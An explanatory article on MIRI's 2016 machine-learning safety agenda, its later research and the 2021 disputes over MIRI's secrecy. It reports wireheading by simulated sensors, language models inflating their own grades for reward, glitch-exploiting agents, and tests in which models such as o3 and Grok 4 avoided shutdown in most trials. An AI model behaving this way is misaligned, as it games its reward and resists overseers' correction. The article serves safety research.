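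This method can fail if the system observes a simulated world. In state C, the system has unplugged its sensors and connected itself to a virtual reality that always contains a sandwich. Whatever it does next, it observes what it would have observed in A, so φ may give both states the same features and C may get the top score. Taylor and colleagues saw no reason for a system to go to this trouble for a sandwich, but thought it more likely if the real task were very difficult.

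Their tentative remedy uses the moment just before C, when the system can still leave the simulation and find that the room has no sandwich. The features at that moment should therefore be far from A's. The designers could require features that change slowly, so that the features cannot jump to match A's one step later. Suppose the features just before C are 10 units from A's and can move at most 1 unit per step. Then C is at least 9 units from A. If A matches G exactly, A scores 0 and C scores −81 or less.

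Taylor and colleagues had not formalized or tested this idea. A limit on each step seems too weak by itself, because the features could still drift to the sandwich's values over ten steps inside the simulation.

Africa and Ting (2025) confirm the incentive in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They prove that if an agent can always give itself the maximum observed reward, and honest work always earns less, the best policy is to tamper. They then trained two small language models using the models' own grades as the reward. On news summaries, Llama-3.1-8B's reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under outside grading. When the grades no longer affected the reward, the models had no such incentive to inflate them. Removing the grades from the reward protects them from manipulation, but it does not give the model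 a goal about the world.

### Limiting extremes

The next three problems are about keeping a system away from strange ways of achieving its goal, on the assumption that the goal will be somewhat wrong. *Conservative concepts* are categories that leave out odd borderline cases. If designers show a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then ask for a new screwdriver, they want an ordinary one. But a simple rule that separates the two groups may also admit a tiny, useless screwdriver that is cheap to make. A rule that admits only the 10,000 example screwdrivers would make the task impossible, because the system cannot copy any of them perfectly.

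MIRI illustrated the difference between conservative concepts and ambiguity identification with the example of a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and has to decide whether to cook the cat. A robot that identifies ambiguity asks whether cats are food, while one with conservative concepts assumes that they are not. The second robot may reject some good food, but that is safer than cooking something that isn't food.

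Taylor and colleagues suggested finding the important features of the training examples, generating new objects that share them, and rejecting anything that looks anomalous. But neural networks make confident mistakes on unusual inputs. In a well-known experiment, a tiny change to a picture of a panda made a classifier 99% confident that it was a gibbon. A system that searches for objects the classifier will accept could find many such errors. Taylor and colleagues were also unsure whether "conservative concept" had a precise meaning. The correction that Yu and colleagues tested on best-of-n sampling also steers away from unfamiliar cases.

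*Impact measures* penalize a system for side effects. A system that builds a house for a homeless family should not tear down the neighbours' houses for materials, and designers cannot list every such harm in advance. One proposal was to predict a few key features of the world, both if the system acts and if it does nothing, and to penalize the system by the distance between the two predictions. But moving into the house would also change the family's life, which counts as impact, so the system could lower its penalty by building the house and keeping the family out.

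Taylor and colleagues hoped to exempt effects caused by achieving the goal, such as the family having somewhere to live. They admitted that this would not separate good effects from bad ones perfectly. The exemption would cover the house later collapsing because of a poor design, but not the acceptable effect of spending money on materials. The system would still have to ask its operator about some effects.

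Researchers have since developed better measures. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, start from *attainable utility preservation*, which penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. They note that it requires calculating the best achievable result for every one of those goals, and that it has neither a principled way to set the size of the penalty nor a guarantee on how often harm occurs. Their own method replaces the calculations with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models, and adjusts the weight λ of the penalty after each action:

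λ(next) = λ + η × (loss − α).

Here η is a step size, α is the target rate of harm, and, in the simplest case, the loss is 1 after a harmful action and 0 after a harmless one. If α is 0.05, one harmful action raises λ as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed the target, and the rates in their experiments were close to the target. This is much weaker than a guarantee of zero significant mistakes, and the method works only if someone can tell after each action whether that action did harm.

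Penalties can still discourage useful actions along with harmful ones. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did favours for each other that could hurt an absent team. A penalty reduced the share of these favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%.

*Mild optimization* limits how hard a system tries. An impact measure, which limits how much the system changes the world, doesn't guarantee this, because the system might put enormous effort into minimizing its measured impact, for example by discreetly keeping bystanders from noticing it. Besides quantilizers, Taylor and colleagues considered penalizing the system for excessive optimization, but nobody had a good measure of optimization. Programmers weaken chess programs by limiting how far ahead they search, to make them enjoyable opponents, but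 a more capable system could get around such a limit by acquiring more computing power.

They also proposed a test that would use games resembling Atari games but containing exploitable glitches, and look for agents that score well without using the glitches. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) does something similar for language-model agents by planting hacks in text-based games. The instructions require the agent to follow the game's rules but do not specify what it may do with the surrounding files.

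AI systems still commonly exploit glitches. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour, including one of a system that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to fake success. They conclude that large general-purpose models have not solved the problem and can make it worse. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) still names Taylor's quantilizers as a possible way forward because they might be easier to correct than maximizers.

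### Removing the incentive to resist

The last problem, *averting instrumental incentives*, is how to remove a system's incentives to use strategies that help with almost any goal. A system can usually achieve more if nobody shuts it down or changes its goal, and if it has more money and computing power. But rewarding it for shutting down on request gives it a reason to make people want to shut it down.

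Another proposal was to leave the system uncertain about its goal, so that it defers to the people who know the goal. Taylor and colleagues objected that the system would defer only as long as it remained uncertain. If a small error in the setup led it to conclude that people ultimately value only the sensation of pleasure, it might gather enormous resources to put as many people as possible on opiates.

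They set three requirements for a system whose operators can switch it from one objective to another:

1. It has no incentive to cause or prevent the switch.
2. It has an incentive to preserve its ability to be switched in future.
3. It has reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect the mechanism that makes the switch.

They knew of no design that met all three. They also considered a system that regards itself as flawed and therefore welcomes correction, but its model of its own flaws could also be wrong.

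Researchers still disagree about how serious the problem is. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a test by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models working through mathematics problems learned partway that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else. In a separate Google DeepMind experiment, telling three models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance.

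Thorstad concludes that such results are weak evidence that future systems would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake. The test involved no significant harm, and most of the problems that remained after clear instructions came from one model. But complying with clear instructions does not meet the 2016 requirements, which concern a system's incentives as well as its behaviour in a test.

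A newer approach targets the incentive directly by training agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In small grid worlds, where agents collect coins and can press a button to extend the game, the trained agents chose each available length about equally often. Thorstad objects that this can make agents much less useful, because they are just as likely to choose the short game when the longer one would let them collect far more coins.

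## How the program ended, and Taylor's account of MIRI's research culture

The machine-learning agenda was one of MIRI's main lines of research for little more than a year. Progress fell short of MIRI's predictions, the three researchers who had worked on the agenda left in 2017, and MIRI turned to research it mostly kept private. In 2021 Taylor publicly described her experience of that turn to secrecy, and former colleagues disputed parts of her account.

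### The first year's results

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, from April 2017, scores each research area from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress). Soares made the predictions.

| Research area | Predicted for 2016 | Scored for 2016 | Predicted for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection (trusting a more intelligent reasoner) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
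| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Only error tolerance and value specification fell short, the two areas where MIRI placed most work on the machine-learning agenda. Error tolerance had also fallen short in 2015, when it scored 1 against a prediction of 3.

These scores are a rough guide. MIRI graded itself, and each score reflects the largest technical result in an area, not the number of results. The agenda was only eight months old at the end of 2016. The predictions for 2017 cover public results only, and Soares based them partly on how many hours researchers would spend on each area, so a 1 doesn't necessarily mean he thought a problem was hopeless.

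### Why Taylor stopped working on the agenda

Taylor gave her own reasons in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, a post on a technical forum that Bensinger (2017) listed among MIRI's research updates in *June 2017 Newsletter*. (AAMLS abbreviates the title of the agenda paper.) She wrote that the problems were very hard and that it was often unclear what a good solution would look like. She was not sure that the problem of environmental goals, the one with the robot and the fake sandwich, even had a recognizable mathematical statement. She had a clearer "aesthetic" for recognizing good solutions in agent foundations.

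The agenda paper supports this complaint, since it expresses uncertainty about how to define some of its main terms. The quantilizer was an exception, but Taylor had worked it out before the agenda began.

She also kept finding other subjects that felt better to think about. Around September 2016 it was logical induction, and in November and December it was why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed. So the agenda's leader spent a good part of its first eight months on other work, which may help explain the low scores.

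Taylor next worked on the problem of "benign induction". Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express. Some of those programs could contain agents with goals of their own, which might predict accurately for a while to gain influence over whoever relies on the predictions. Taylor looked for methods of induction that would avoid this. The work was related to KWIK learning, which she had studied for the agenda's problem of ambiguity identification. MIRI later cited one of her posts on benign induction among the discussions that led it to study how parts of an AI system might come to work against the whole. It called this one of its more significant research shifts of 2017.

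### The departures

MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* announced that LaVictoire and Taylor had left and that four new full-time researchers had joined. It said that research priorities had "shifted somewhat" as a result, but gave no reason for the departures. Taylor's post explains why she stopped working on the agenda, which may not be why she left MIRI. Critch says he was at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, before he moved to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

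According to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), the agenda's researchers had moved on to other projects "on good terms". MIRI still considered the problems highly important and said it returned to them regularly. But it had reduced its focus on them because they had proved "less obviously tractable" than its other research so far.

By the time of the same review, MIRI had reorganised its research areas and placed most of the agenda under "robust delegation", the problem of handing a task to another agent that one can trust. MIRI scored that area 4 for 2017, against a prediction of 1. It based the score mainly on clearer thinking about Goodhart's law and on progress on how an agent can trust its successors, which is an older agent-foundations problem. The work on Goodhart's law is relevant to the agenda, but the score does not show that the eight problems had become easier.

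MIRI raised about $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total, so lack of money does not explain the agenda's decline. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, after giving only $500,000 in 2016. It had kept the 2016 grant small because it was not convinced that MIRI's approach was more valuable than other research directions and found the technical quality hard to judge. Those reservations were mainly about agent foundations, so they were not a judgment of Taylor's agenda.

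An outside reviewer of AI safety charities had the opposite concern, writing in *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* that MIRI's announced move toward machine learning had seemed a mistake but had turned out smaller than expected. Most of MIRI's published work was still on agent foundations, work that few people elsewhere would have done.

### MIRI's turn to private research

Between August 2016 and April 2017, MIRI's senior staff came to believe that AGI would probably arrive sooner than they had thought. One reason was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Within a few months it went from being unable to beat even weak professionals to dominating the best, with fairly general methods and no great conceptual advance.

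Taylor had justified the machine-learning agenda as preparation for AGI that came soon and resembled existing systems. MIRI agreed that shorter timelines made such a resemblance more likely, but its new research sought an alternative to gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections that trains neural networks. In *2018 update*, Soares (2018) described this as a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". He believed that AGI built on principles like those of existing systems would be too opaque to align in practice, even after major progress on making such systems robust.

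Much of the new work was private. In April 2017 MIRI said it would keep its exploratory research out of public view until at least late that year. By November 2018 it had made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning results stayed inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

Soares gave several reasons, the first being that alignment research might help other people build more powerful AI. He used two comparisons to show why this is hard to predict. Interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, makes errors visible but doesn't make computers faster, so a discovery like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a picture, but it was central to developing machine-learning systems that can. An insight into alignment might resemble either one, and it could take years to find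 out which.

He also reported that MIRI's researchers had been holding back from ideas they had not yet checked for danger. They said they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. He thought the time spent explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders was better spent on research.

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and show donors that its work was worth funding, and outside researchers would lose the benefit of its results. He still expected it to speed up MIRI's research overall.

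In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Research this speculative often fails, so this doesn't show that secrecy was to blame. But one researcher who had done secret work at MIRI concluded after leaving that secrecy had slowed the research significantly by removing the feedback that public work receives. The researcher also recalled an assumption at MIRI that "something would happen" if the team found a good enough result, though it was unclear what.

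In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee confirmed that MIRI had the policy because it feared speeding up progress toward superintelligence. The employee added that this fear was not why MIRI published no exhaustive list of its outputs and spending.

### What Taylor said in 2021

Taylor published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* in October 2021. CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit with close ties to MIRI that runs workshops on reasoning. Her post responded to a former member's account of Leverage Research, another organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area. She argued that most of what people considered bad at Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR. Much of the post is about the wider community, but several claims concern how MIRI handled research and information.

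According to Taylor, MIRI became very secretive as its leaders' timelines shortened. Many of her colleagues had secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. She and other researchers were told not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

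MIRI's statements match Taylor's account on the timing and the motive. MIRI wrote in 2018 that it had been disclosing less since early 2017, when Taylor was still there, and it cited the danger of hastening AGI from the start. It didn't mention a rule against asking colleagues about their projects. Soares presented the 2018 policy as a way to make internal sharing easier, since researchers could discuss an idea first and consider its dangers only before releasing it widely. But he was writing more than a year after Taylor left, and researchers can talk freely within one project while knowing nothing about other projects.

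In the discussion of Taylor's post, one critic assumed that MIRI had tried to compartmentalise some information. Commenters argued largely about whether such rules were reasonable. One defended them, saying that even trustworthy people occasionally reveal secrets by accident, so an organisation should tell each person only what their work requires. Another objected that the secrecy of mainstream organisations didn't justify MIRI's, because if their policies were good enough, MIRI would be unnecessary.

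Taylor also described pressure to accept short timelines. She doubted that human-level AI was close, and wrote that people put "quite a lot of effort" into changing her mind and convincing her that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. Someone in the community told her that disagreeing meant she thought she was better than Yudkowsky at judging how to reason. She later added a note that Yudkowsky would reject that argument.

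MIRI had reported in April 2017 that its researchers had no consensus on timelines. As a group, they gave a medium-to-high probability to scenarios in which nobody had built AGI by 2035. In 2018 Soares again mentioned significant disagreement. By these accounts, Taylor was not alone in her doubts. She could still have faced the pressure she described, since an organisation can contain disagreement and make it uncomfortable to hold one of the views.

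Taylor said, for example, that people discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive, because a serious public conversation about timelines might bring AI sooner. She later published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was. MIRI discussed timelines publicly in 2017, including its reasons for shortening them, so it had no general ban on the subject. Its public statements do not settle what anyone told Taylor about her post.

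Taylor also said that executives discouraged her from revealing things that would harm the "brand" of MIRI and CFAR. She said concern about public relations also kept much discussion of possible corruption in related organisations off the internet. Nobody pressured her to sign a non-disclosure agreement, but she argued that restrictions on speech are hard to challenge when they also cover talk about the restrictions.

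Taylor disclosed that she had a psychotic break in October 2017, after leaving MIRI, and wrote that the environment she described had influenced it.

Taylor's account of MIRI was partly positive. She called the research "very fun (at least for a time)" and said MIRI had not overloaded her schedule. She did not regret choosing MIRI over Google or a university, and had no reason to think either would have been better for her career or intellectual well-being.

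### The replies

Soares, who had been Taylor's executive director, replied in a comment. He was sorry that her time at MIRI had ended badly and named quantilizers among her valuable contributions. He worried that criticism from a former employer could discourage people from speaking up. He believed Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but thought she had misunderstood some of the conversations. He recalled regular miscommunication between them before she left. He said a comment by a user called orthonormal more or less matched his own recollection of events.

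His example was Taylor's description of MIRI's "world-saving plan". She had written that Soares often spoke of the need for a plan that worked backward from a world safe from AI. Such a plan might be, for instance, that "we" must use an AI limited to a narrow task to design nanotechnology, then use the nanotechnology to create a digital emulation of a human. Soares replied that this was his best concrete idea at the time but that he did not have much confidence in it, and that by "we" he had meant humanity, not MIRI.

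MIRI's strategy from the period supports part of each account. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) does reason backward from a good long-term future to an AI that carries out a small set of scientific and engineering tasks, much like the task AI of the 2016 agenda. But it says anyone from a small startup to a large international collaboration might build the system, which fits Soares's explanation of "we".

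Taylor answered that she had meant the plan only as an example and that MIRI didn't have to be the group to carry it out. She added a link to his clarification in her post and thanked him for his reply. In this exchange, neither of them discussed the rule about colleagues' projects or the discouraged forecast.

A person who had spent six years first at CFAR and then at MIRI wrote that their experience was very unlike Taylor's, but that this "in no way implies that her account is false". They objected to treating MIRI and CFAR as one organisation, because the two had very different expectations of their staff and different rules about confidential information. Another commenter had posted a list of claims about CFAR, and someone who worked there from 2016 to 2020 called several of them "flatly false". Those claims were not from Taylor's post.

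Some readers rejected the comparison with Leverage. They thought the harm there was worse and of a different kind, and that Taylor's post had drawn attention away from it when former members were only beginning to speak.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, wrote the reply that most affected the post's reception. He argued that Taylor had left out important context, though he acknowledged that he lacked hard evidence for all of his points. The context he supplied had little to do with MIRI's research policies. Taylor responded in December 2021 with another post, *Occupational Infohazards*, in which she noted that several people, including Yudkowsky, had called the omission serious enough to be misleading. By then, reader votes had lowered her October post's score from above 200 to 61, while Alexander's comment stood at 382.
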